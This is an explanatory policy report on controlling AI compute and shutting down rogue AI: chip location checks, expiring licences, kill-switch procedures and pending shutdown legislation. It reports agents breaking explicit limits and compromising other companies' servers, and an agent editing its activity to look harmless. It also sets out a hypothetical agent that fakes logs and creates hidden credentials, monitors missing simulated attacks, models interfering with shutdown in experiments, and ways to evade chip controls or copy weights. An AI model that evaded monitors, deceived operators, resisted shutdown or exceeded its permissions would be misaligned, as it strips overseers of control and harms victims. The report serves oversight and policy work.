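The best argument for identity checks is that they give investigators somewhere to start. A cloud company that knows its customers can also notice when ten apparently separate accounts have the same owner, which would make it harder for a customer to stay below a limit by splitting work among accounts.

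### Could a chip prove where it is?

A customer can lie about where a chip is, but a signal can't travel faster than light. In optical fibre it covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres a millisecond. A location check could use this as follows:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its manufacturer built into it, and sends back the result.
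3. The server confirms that the signature belongs to that chip and measures how long the reply took.
4. Half the time, multiplied by the speed of the signal, gives the greatest possible distance.

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delays. A dishonest operator can make the chip look further away by delaying its reply, but can't make it look closer over ordinary fibre. Microwave links are faster and would raise the limit to about 1,500 kilometres.

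How well the method works depends on the distance from China. Singapore is nearly 2,000 kilometres away, so a chip's reply to a server there within 10 milliseconds would rule out China. Bangkok is just over 800 kilometres from the southern edge of China's Yunnan province, so a server there would need a reply within 8 milliseconds. Near the Chinese border, the check would need a server very close to the data centre.

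A passing result also doesn't show who is using the chip. A chip in Malaysia would pass whether its user was in Kuala Lumpur or Shanghai, so location checks can catch smuggling but not forbidden renting. If a chip doesn't reply, it could be in China or switched off in a warehouse, and someone would have to go and look to find out which.

An industry group that includes Nvidia had objected that tracking chips was untested and might not be technically possible. On 30 November 2026, with Congress about to question its chief executive, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas customers to install software that can track its processors' location. Eastland reports that the requirement applies to "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, and that the US government can use the results in audits. The industry can no longer easily argue that tracking is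 impossible, but a determined cheat might still defeat the software, because the customer controls the machine it runs on.

### Licences that expire

A location check only reports a problem, whereas a chip with an expiring licence would slow down or stop in response. Sastry and colleagues list remote enforcement through hardware as a possible policy, and an expiring licence is one way to do it.

The manufacturer would give each chip a licence, a small digitally signed file that allows a set number of operations. A counter inside the chip would track how many it had used. An H100-class chip running at 10¹⁵ operations a second would use about 2.6 × 10²¹ in 30 days, so a licence for that number would last at least a month. The owner would then request another, and the manufacturer would issue it only if the chip had passed its location check. Counting operations is safer than using an expiry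 date, because an owner could set the chip's clock back.

This would solve the problem of the silent chip. A smuggler could keep the chip offline, but it would stop being useful once its budget ran out. But every honest owner would depend on the licence issuer. A fault in the issuer's system could shut down a hospital's computers along with a smuggler's, and a government that controlled the issuer could use it to pressure another country over something unrelated to AI.

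Sastry and colleagues also list two controls on large training runs. Hardware limits on the connections between chips would make it harder to combine thousands of them for one run. Multiparty control would require several parties to approve such a run. But limiting connections would do little to stop many small agents that can each run on a few chips.

### Keeping the owner out of the chip

All of these controls depend on the secret key and the counter. If an owner could copy the key out of a chip, a cheap computer in Singapore could use it to answer every location check while the chip ran in China. An owner who could reset the counter would never need another licence.

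Chip designers can make a chip run only control software signed by the manufacturer, hide the chip's secret key in its circuits, and add sensors that erase the key if someone opens the package. But a smuggler can work on the chip in a private laboratory for as long as necessary, perhaps with equipment paid for by a government. Giving each chip its own key helps, because extracting one key doesn't unlock the other chips. A flaw in the software that all the chips share would be much worse, because finding it once could let smugglers bypass the controls on every chip.

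Nvidia has already had trouble enforcing a milder restriction. In 2021 it sold a graphics card, the RTX 3060, that was supposed to halve its speed when it detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the limit, and by 2022 outside programmers had found a way to remove it from similar cards. A government that wanted to train a leading AI model would try harder than those programmers, who only wanted to earn a little more from mining.

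That history is a reason not to rely on the chip alone. Tamper resistance could still be worthwhile if it made smuggling slow and expensive, or if it made tampering leave damage that an inspector could see.

### The objections from Nvidia and China

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued against building back doors or kill switches into chips, because hackers and hostile governments could use them too. This is a serious objection to expiring licences, because anyone who stole the issuer's signing key or found a flaw in the mechanism might be able to disable a large share of the world's AI computing. It is a weaker objection to location checks, which only require the chip to respond to a query. Nvidia has since accepted that distinction in practice by introducing its tracking software.

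A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a less powerful chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. China has an interest in making the American controls look sinister, but Chinese buyers also have good reason not to want a chip that sends data to a company under American law. Buyers in Brazil or Indonesia have the same reason, and those countries matter more here because American law already keeps the best chips out of China.

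Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, makes a broader commercial argument, reported by The Business Times, that keeping Nvidia out of China gives its competitor Huawei a protected market in which to improve its chips. Tianhe-2 is some evidence for this. But China has wanted its own chip industry for decades and would be unlikely to abandon that goal if Nvidia's chips were easier to buy. The controls may speed up Huawei's progress and still leave Chinese developers with less computing power for several years. That delay could be worth Huawei's faster progress if AI becomes most dangerous during those years, though nobody can know that in advance.

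### What the rules miss

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken to China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a middle estimate of 140,000 for 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Huang maintains that Nvidia never knowingly broke the law, but a congressman who was present at his closed testimony on 1 December 2026 said he accepted that some of its chips had ended up in China. Better records in other countries would help. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, The Vanguard USA reports.

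New requirements also do little about chips that have already shipped. The rental rule can apply to them if their use changes, and Nvidia can offer tracking software for some of them, but an owner who is hiding a chip won't install it. No one can add a tamper-resistant counter to a finished chip. Older chips will matter less as they fail and newer ones outperform them, but this could take several years.

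Better algorithms let developers do more with the same hardware. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, then after three years the 750 chips that fit under the rental limit could do what takes 6,000 today. BIS could lower the limit to keep up, but it would then cover increasing numbers of ordinary businesses, and the chips would become too few to detect. Controls on computing power can therefore delay the most advanced abilities, but they are much worse at permanently preventing people from getting abilities that already exist.

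Export controls also don't address harm from an approved owner, whose duties come from safety laws and its own promises. OpenAI didn't smuggle the chips that its agents used to attack Hugging Face, and the UK AI Security Institute is part of a government that the United States trusts. A location check would have found all of those chips where they were supposed to be.

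## Can a supercomputer be switched off in time?

An operator can usually switch off a supercomputer in time if they are willing, know what it is running and act before the software spreads to other machines. Stopping it without the operator's help takes much longer. Large data centres have their own generators, so cutting off the electricity supply might not stop the machine for a day or more. Chips that needed a regular licence to keep working would shut down when it expired, but today's leading AI chips don't work that way.

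### Six steps, from an alert to the power line

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) sets out six steps for stopping an AI system that has escaped its operators' control. The paper, written for the Climate Solutions Lab at Brown University, covers only the United States. Cutting grid power comes last because it is the least precise and most costly step.

| Step | Who acts | What they do | Why it might fail |
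|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection | The developer, or the company using the model | Monitor the system and notice a problem | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Cutting access | The developer or cloud provider | Disconnect the system from the network and cancel its logins | It has logins that nobody knows about |
| 3. Stopping the model | The developer | Shut down the software that runs it | Copies are already running on machines the developer doesn't control |
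| 4. Closing the facility | The data centre's operator | Turn off the computers | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Forced disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges and the building's owner | Block every network connection to the site | There are many companies to reach, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
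| 6. Cutting grid power | The electricity company, grid operator or government | Disconnect the site from the grid | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers outside the US |

Detection matters most because nobody will take the other steps until someone notices a problem. Anthropic ran its automated monitors ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. The monitors missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs, caught eight in all ten, and caught the other 12 in some runs but not others. Anthropic designed the attacks for this test, so the result doesn't show what share of ordinary misbehaviour would escape notice, but it does show that an agent could escape detection by chance.

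OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only six days after they had gone. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it is easier to design an alarm for a past incident than for a future one.

A company that controls the servers can stop an agent quickly once its staff know about it. Salesforce's MuleSoft division sells Agent Kill Switch, which can halt a single request, one agent or a customer's entire account, and blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims the shutdown works even if the agent tries to evade it. No such product can block a login that an agent has stolen without the owner's knowledge.

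Turning off the machine itself is simple for the operator. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American research organisation RAND, who calls a local cut-off "probably technically trivial" and says, "You literally unplug a cable."

The operator can cut the power with switches inside the building, between the generators and the computers, which stops the machine whatever the backup system does. Many machine rooms have an emergency button for this. The electricity company can also cut the power, but its switch is outside the building, and the generators start when it opens.

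Forcibly disconnecting a supercomputer from the internet has a similar problem. A large data centre usually has several fibre lines from different carriers, so that one accident can't take it offline. Authorities would have to find and block them all. If they succeeded, the system would keep running but couldn't reach anyone.

Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why the authorities might need the electricity company. The developer might refuse to act, or be unable to. The system might have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it. Or people might not agree quickly enough that they had lost control. A capable system could cause any of these failures by deceiving or coercing the people who would otherwise order a shutdown, so they warn against assuming that all four are unlikely to happen together.

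That scenario requires a system that can deceive many people for a long time, but parts of it occurred in the incidents of 2026. One agent in the UK institute's runs edited its public activity to look harmless, although it couldn't persuade the maintainer to accept its code. Stuart Russell told a conference in November that OpenAI had "lost control of a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure" to its agents. But OpenAI contained them within about a day of noticing, which suggests that detecting the problem took longer than containing it.

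### An agent on rented machines

Colgan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented case. A mid-sized company licenses a model from a leading developer and trains it further for commercial hacking work. The company runs the agent on rented capacity in a colocation data centre, a building that houses many companies' computers. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into the systems of a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extracting payments it calls consulting fees.

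The first three steps fail. The agent gives the company false logs, so the company's monitoring shows nothing wrong. It creates new credentials under the company's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of them to cancel. The developer can't stop the model, because the model's licence covers what the company may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the agent or the hardware.

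The building's owner could still switch off the company's machines. But the company would have a valid contract, paid bills and nothing unusual in its logs, so the owner might reasonably ask for a court order first. The internet carriers and the electricity company would have a further reason to hesitate, because blocking every line or cutting the building's power would also cut off the other tenants, who would have done nothing wrong and might include hospitals.

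The quickest solution would probably be to convince the company that its logs were false, since it has no obvious reason to protect an agent committing crimes in its name. Victims could provide records from their own systems, which the agent might not have been able to alter. The company could then turn off the machines it rents. This would take longer if no one had yet traced the attacks to the right company.

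Colgan and colleagues deliberately chose a moderately dangerous system because officials would have to follow the law when dealing with it, whereas they might quickly override legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilisation. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) describes the main difficulty as legal and points out that an agent might copy itself elsewhere while the authorities waited for a court order.

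The example also shows why a shutdown plan can't cover only the largest machines. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run a dangerous agent are smaller, more numerous and harder to detect than the sites that could train one.

### What happens when the grid goes dead

A typical data centre has batteries and diesel generators for backup power. The batteries take over almost instantly and last about 5 to 15 minutes, which is long enough for the generators to start, usually in less than a minute. Many sites store enough fuel to run the generators for one or two days, and they can run for longer with regular deliveries and maintenance.

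Fuel is a much bigger problem for a huge site than for a small one. A diesel generator burns roughly 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour of electricity. A 10 MW site, enough for about 7,500 H100 chips, would burn 2,700 litres an hour, so a 30,000-litre tanker would last 11 hours. A site that drew 946 MW, the capacity of Colossus 2, would need eight or nine tankers an hour. Police could easily stop that convoy, but they might not notice a couple of tankers a day arriving at an ordinary business park.

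Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres kept running on backup power after losing their grid connection. Grid records from Virginia, which has an unusually high concentration of data centres, show that this can be routine. On 10 July 2024, a surge protector failed on a transmission line, causing a series of voltage dips, each lasting only milliseconds. About 60 data centres automatically switched to backup power, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts*.

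The data centres left the grid without being ordered to. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, called the loss of about 1,500 MW of demand "customer-initiated", according to the American Public Power Association. Power Magazine reports that most of that demand stayed off the grid for hours. Equipment in the data centres counted the voltage dips, and after three in a minute it typically kept the building on backup power until someone reconnected it by hand.

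PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, recorded another transfer of about 1,500 MW in February 2025 and its largest so far on 22 July 2026. That same month, the US Energy Department told East Coast data centres to use their backup generators during a heatwave so that residents could have more power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). A rogue system's data centre would therefore be designed to withstand being disconnected by its electricity company.

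The Virginia events suggest that the grid could cope with a sudden disconnection. According to NERC's *Incident Review*, in July 2024 the frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and settled after about four minutes, and operators had to lower the local voltage, which had risen to 7% above normal. A much larger site could cause more trouble, especially if several disconnected at once. The Virginia events lasted hours, so they don't prove that a site could run for days.

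Some AI companies now generate their own electricity. Anthropic is investing $3.4 billion in gas turbines at its sites, according to TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*. RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* describes generators that power a new data centre until it gets a full grid connection. Cutting the grid supply would do little to a site that can run entirely on its own turbines. Someone would have to close the gas pipeline or enter the site and turn off the turbines.

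Other machines have much less protection from power cuts. Scientific centres often give backup power only to storage, networking and management systems, because researchers can rerun an interrupted job. Some owners of AI training clusters make the same choice, because training can resume from a saved copy. Cutting the grid supply would stop the processors at these sites almost immediately, but officials would need to know what backup power a site had before relying on this method.

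### Would the machine break down without people?

A supercomputer needs a lot of maintenance, so a system that got rid of its operators might soon stop working. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days while Meta was training Llama 3, a language model, on 16,384 H100 chips. Of these, 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours. At that rate, the chance of a whole day without an unexpected interruption would be less than 1 in 2,000.

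The run was fragile because the chips worked in step, so a single failure could force the whole job to restart. Individually, the chips were fairly reliable. Graphics processors accounted for 58.7% of the unexpected interruptions, which gives a rough failure rate:

1. 419 × 0.587 ≈ 246 interruptions
2. 246 ÷ 16,384 ≈ 1.5% of the chips in 54 days
3. 1.5% × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 10% of the chips in a year

*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives a narrower count for the same run. It attributes 30.1% of the interruptions to failures of the processors, including the links between them, and 17.2% to failures of their memory. Together, these work out to about 8% of the chips in a year. Some of these chips will work again after a reset, so the share that fails permanently is probably lower.

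Without people, training would stop within hours unless software restarted it. Developers usually restarted interrupted jobs by hand, according to *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024). The developers of Salamandra, a family of language models from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, also had to submit a new job after every error. But *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) notes that the scheduler can be set to start the next job automatically. El Capitan's scheduler can do this too.

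Larger companies have automated much more of the work. Meta's software kept the Llama 3 run doing useful training for more than 90% of the time. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, reached 97% over three months on 9,600 chips, despite more than 44,000 detected failures. These figures weaken the idea that training would stop quickly, though both companies had engineers on hand to replace broken parts.

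A supercomputer that nobody repaired would eventually run out of spare parts. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a training run on 480 chips in 60 nodes, with four spare nodes. Hardware problems occurred almost every week. If each problem had disabled a node and nobody had repaired it, the spares would have lasted about a month, and the run would then have had to continue on fewer chips.

Inference would last much longer, because each copy of a model needs only a few chips and the other copies keep running if one fails. Suppose 16,384 chips run 2,048 copies on eight chips each, and 10% of the chips fail in a year. The chance that all eight of a copy's chips survive is 0.9⁸, or 43%, so about 880 copies would still be running at the end of the year. If software regrouped the surviving chips, they could run about 1,840 copies.

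That estimate may be optimistic. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 chips at Meta. If the failure rate is proportional to the number of chips, a job on eight chips would fail about every six weeks. A restart would fix some of those failures, but not a broken chip.

If a supercomputer were abandoned, its shared equipment would probably fail first. A broken pump could cut off the cooling to hundreds of chips, which would shut themselves down within minutes to avoid damage. Generators need fuel and servicing, and someone has to keep paying for a rented site. The machine might stop after days or keep answering requests for months, so waiting for it to fail is too unreliable for an emergency plan.

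### Reasons to hesitate

Operators may be slow to use a switch even if it works perfectly. Shutting down a system disrupts operations and puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. Vermeer told Hall that companies have an incentive not to use a kill switch, even where one would be trivial to build. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which warns of human extinction, makes a similar point about companies that would have to turn off their own source of revenue.

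A shutdown could also harm the public. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is rapidly becoming integral to American critical infrastructure and that its adoption is outpacing the safeguards. If a hospital or a power company relied on a model, suddenly switching the model off could cause some of the harm that the shutdown was supposed to prevent. Hackers might even try to trigger a shutdown (The Indian Express, 2026).

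Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School argues that companies need to decide in advance how they will respond. OpenAI's rule that staff must pause the work unless they can quickly rule out a false alarm is a good example, because nobody has to persuade others to stop. A pause also leaves the model's weights intact, so the company can restart the model after a false alarm. A hospital that relies on the model would still need a way to keep working during the pause.

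The system might resist being switched off, since some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down in experiments. Sceptics such as Summerfield and colleagues think these contrived tests are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects to the word "rogue" in descriptions of real incidents because it unhelpfully makes software sound human. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* counters that companies have found a reason to dismiss each warning sign, either that the test was contrived or that the model was too incompetent to succeed.

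Both sides have a point, but a shutdown switch that the model's software can't reach would work whichever side is right, provided that a person was willing to use it.

### Copies on other machines

Turning off one machine does not stop a copy of the model on another. How serious this is depends on whether the model itself has moved or only the software that turns its outputs into actions. That software is small and can run on almost any computer, but if the model is still on the developer's servers, the developer can stop the agent by refusing its requests. When OpenAI's agents took over a rented machine at Modal, they gained a new base for their attack but still needed OpenAI's servers to run the models.

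If someone copies the weights as well, the developer loses that control. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each would take up 1,000 gigabytes. Copying it at 630 megabytes a second, the average speed of the alleged theft from Tianjin, would take about 26 minutes. OpenAI's staff have 30 minutes after an alert to rule out a false alarm before they must pause the work, so the copy could be finished while they were still checking, and a court order would come far too late.

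Developers can slow this down by limiting how fast data can leave the building. At one megabyte a second, the same copy would take more than 11 days, which would give staff a realistic chance of noticing. The limit would have to apply to all outgoing connections combined, since a thief could otherwise split the file among them. It would also have to leave room for the text the model sends to its users, which is tiny by comparison.

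The copy would also need hardware to run on. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 13 of them. To run itself elsewhere, an agent would have to rent or steal two large AI servers, and the owner might notice the bill or the missing capacity. Smaller models are easier to hide because some can run on a single chip.

Colgan and colleagues accept that their analysis doesn't apply to every agent. They write that switching off a system is unlikely to work if it can set itself up on new machines faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown. The problem is even harder when a model's weights have been published, because strangers may have thousands of copies before anyone discovers that the model is dangerous. Stopping one agent that uses such a model is still worthwhile, but the model will remain available to anyone who wants to start another.

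### If the system has spread around the world

In a 2025 paper for RAND, Vermeer studied the worst case, in which a hostile AI system has spread to computers across the world and nobody can list them all. He considered three drastic responses, and each has serious problems.

The first is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth to produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electronics and power grids over a huge area. The pulse might not destroy well-protected computers, but it could cut off electricity to hospitals and water systems for months. Other nuclear states might also mistake the launch for an attack.

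Shutting down the global internet would do less permanent damage and could stop the copies from coordinating. But the internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, and governments would have to persuade or force most of them to disconnect. Copies that already had everything they needed would keep running, and the people trying to find them would have lost their best means of communication.

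The remaining option is to use other software against the system. One version would spread widely and compete with it for computing power. Another, which Vermeer calls "hunter/killer" AI, would track down the system and disrupt it. This approach would do the least damage if it worked, but its developers would have to release a program that could break into computers around the world. They would also have to trust that they could control it, which the incidents of 2026 give them reason to doubt.

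Vermeer told Hall that stopping a system on a global scale would be "almost impossible". He believes local measures could have been enough for the incidents so far, which is a strong argument for acting while a system is still in one place.

Somani and colleagues (2025) address that earlier stage in another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. They cover how to detect a loss of control, whom to alert and how to contain the system, and they urge governments and companies to plan for this in advance. Colgan and colleagues use the report's definition of loss of control, which requires only that the consequences be potentially catastrophic. This definition is useful in an emergency plan because officials who waited for proof of a catastrophe would act too late.

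Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley suggests a way to stop copies without finding them. Each data-centre chip would need to receive a message from the authorities every minute and would stop working if the message didn't arrive. This is a much stricter version of a licence that expires after a month. A brief network fault could stop thousands of innocent users' machines. The Indian Express reports that such changes to chip design could take years. A copy could still run on older chips until they wore out.

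## Who has the legal power to order a shutdown?

Owners can switch off their own machines, but as of early December 2026 no American law specifically gives officials the power to force an unwilling owner to do so. Congress and California are considering proposals to create that power. The main federal bill would probably not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was testing the agents and had not released the model most of them ran on.

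### The shutdown that export law caused

The US government has already cut off public access to two AI models, though it had to use a law meant for something else. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic said the government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to find and exploit security flaws. The department lifted the controls later that month.

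Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises an article in which Alan Rozenshtein argues that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal standard for using it. Export law is also poorly suited to an emergency because it controls who may receive a technology. The June order would not necessarily have stopped Anthropic's American staff from running the models, and a company that could verify nationality could have obeyed it and kept serving Americans.

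Other routes are no quicker. Colgan and colleagues found that no US authority could lawfully cut a data centre's power fast.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) would give the Secretary of Homeland Security the power to order a shutdown through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026.

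The bill has two main coverage tests. Developing the AI system must have taken computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

The first test sets a high threshold. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, $100 million buys 40 million chip-hours. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, that is about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the same price, DeepSeek's V3 would have cost roughly $7 million to train, so a model like it would fall far below the threshold however dangerous it was. The department would have to update the definitions every year and could change what they cover.

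The second test excludes most scientific machines. The laboratory that runs El Capitan doesn't sell access to an AI model, and the bill exempts systems used only for personal, academic or non-commercial purposes.

A covered company would have to be able to stop its model from answering requests, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down completely. Lieu's office also lists the ability to throttle, or slow down, a system. Under the bill's text, however, the department would only have to consider requiring throttling and other partial measures, such as disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version.

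After an incident, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The company reports the incident to the department within 15 days of becoming aware of it.
2. The Secretary consults the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. If the Secretary determines that a covered incident has occurred, the department can order anything from the suspension of one account to a full shutdown.
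3. The company carries out the order, keeps the model's weights and records, and warns users who might lose service.
4. Officials verify that the company has obeyed, and the Secretary reports to Congress.
5. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force meanwhile, and if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

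A company that broke the rules could face a fine of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order. OpenAI plans to spend an average of about $137 million a day on computing in 2026, so even the larger fine might look affordable to a company that expected to gain a lot by continuing. The Attorney General could also ask a court to intervene, which would probably worry the company more.

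The Secretary can give an order only after an incident has happened, although Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports the bill, praised it for letting the government act on a "credible risk of catastrophic harm". This limit may matter little in practice, because some covered incidents needn't hurt anyone, such as a model interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction or hiding its actions from a monitor. Otherwise, unintended behaviour must kill at least ten people, cause $100 million in economic damage or meet the bill's definition of loss of control.

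### Would it have covered the Hugging Face attack?

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) claims that the bill addresses the problems behind the attack. But the draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, and the bill's conditions don't fit the attack well.

| Condition in the bill | The Hugging Face attack | Does it apply? |
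|---|---|---|
| More than $100 million of computing | Two of OpenAI's most capable models | Very probably |
| The company offers the system to others | GPT-5.6 Sol was public, but about 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model | Only to a small share of the agents |
| At least $500 million in revenue from the system in the previous year | The research model had no customers, and GPT-5.6 Sol came out in 2026 | Not on a literal reading |
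| The incident happens outside structured testing | The agents were taking a hacking test but attacked another company's servers | Disputable |
| The incident is of a listed kind | Nobody died, but agents broke explicit limits | Arguable |

The revenue condition could exclude almost any new model, since a model released in March has no revenue from the previous year. The department could avoid this by treating all of OpenAI's GPT models as one technology, but that still might not cover a research model that OpenAI had never offered to anyone.

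Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points to the exemption for tests as another obstacle. A lawyer for OpenAI would argue that the entire attack was part of an evaluation. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming, or adversarial testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, and that Hugging Face's production servers were not part of one. But the exemption also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define, so OpenAI would have a reasonable case.

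The definition of loss of control causes a further difficulty because it requires a system to pursue a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. OpenAI intended its agents to pass the test but had not authorised their method. The definition's examples are more helpful to the government, since they include a system that disobeys its operator in a high-stakes setting or changes its safety restrictions without permission.

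Exempting tests makes sense because developers need to find out what their models do under pressure, and they might run easier tests if every bad result could lead to a government order. But the exemption should end once a test affects someone else's computers. Without that limit, the bill might not cover incidents like the UK institute's, which happened during a hacking exercise.

Even a bill that covered the attack would not have stopped it, because Hugging Face had shut the agents out before OpenAI noticed anything suspicious. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, so a report due within 15 days could have arrived as late as 4 August. The bill would be more useful if a company knew about a continuing problem and refused to act.

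### Leaving the switch with the developer

The AI Emergency Button Act from Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a shutdown switch. The developer, not the government, would decide when to use it.

On 16 September 2026 Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He thought the requirement was so open-ended that it could affect search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy rejected this because another study could delay action. The episode doesn't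 show how many senators would support the bill.

Paul's worry about scope is reasonable, but a computing threshold like Lieu's would address most of it. A more serious weakness is that Kennedy's bill relies on a company to shut down its own model when doing so would lose the company money. The bill would help a developer that wanted to stop a model but had never built a way to do it. The problem in July was different, because OpenAI could stop its agents but didn't know what they were doing.

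Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut models down. Kennedy's bill and Lieu's would both meet that demand, so the poll doesn't settle who should have the power to order a shutdown.

### California changes its mind

California nearly required a shutdown capability in 2024. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September, would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly. Developers would have needed this capability before training began, and it had to cover training as well as finished models, including unreleased research models. Operators of large computing clusters would also have needed a way to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run models. Newsom objected that the bill applied only to the largest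 and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

The incidents of 2026 led Governor Newsom to reconsider. On 18 September he ordered state agencies to recommend, by 16 November, how California could require a kill switch and which further incidents companies should have to report. The order didn't require any company to install a kill switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

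The agencies' report went further than SB 1047 by recommending that the state be able to order a shutdown. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The order would take effect at once, but a developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order when the danger had passed. An investigation would follow every order.

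Saxena writes in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that the state could use the power only when a developer couldn't or wouldn't contain its own system. This is better than either federal bill because the company, which knows its machines best, would have the first chance to act, and officials would not have to wait for an incident. The recommendations would also make large developers demonstrate that they can shut a model down, whereas Lieu's bill only requires them to maintain the ability, and an untested switch may not work.

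According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the report also recommends cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. It would let the state limit the use of AI to design more AI, and have officials consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose their own.

A state's power to order a shutdown is also limited. Many of the largest machines, such as Colossus 2 in Tennessee, are outside California, so the state would have to rely on its authority over companies that do business in California. El Capitan is in California, but it belongs to the federal government, and a state generally can't give orders to a federal weapons laboratory.

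California has also acted under existing law. In November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face (KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026)). A lawsuit can make a company pay for past harm and perhaps change its behaviour, but it is far too slow to stop a system in an emergency.

### Stopping before anything goes wrong

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would intervene much earlier. It would ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and temporarily pause advanced AI development above 10²⁵ operations, the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. At the prices assumed above, that much computing would cost about $17 million, a sixth of the threshold in Lieu's bill.

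A pause of this kind doesn't depend on detecting a rogue agent in time, and it could cover models that a company never releases. It would also stop a lot of harmless work, and the United States could not impose it on developers in China. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported in September that senators didn't expect this bill to advance, or Kennedy's, or a safety bill from Josh Hawley.

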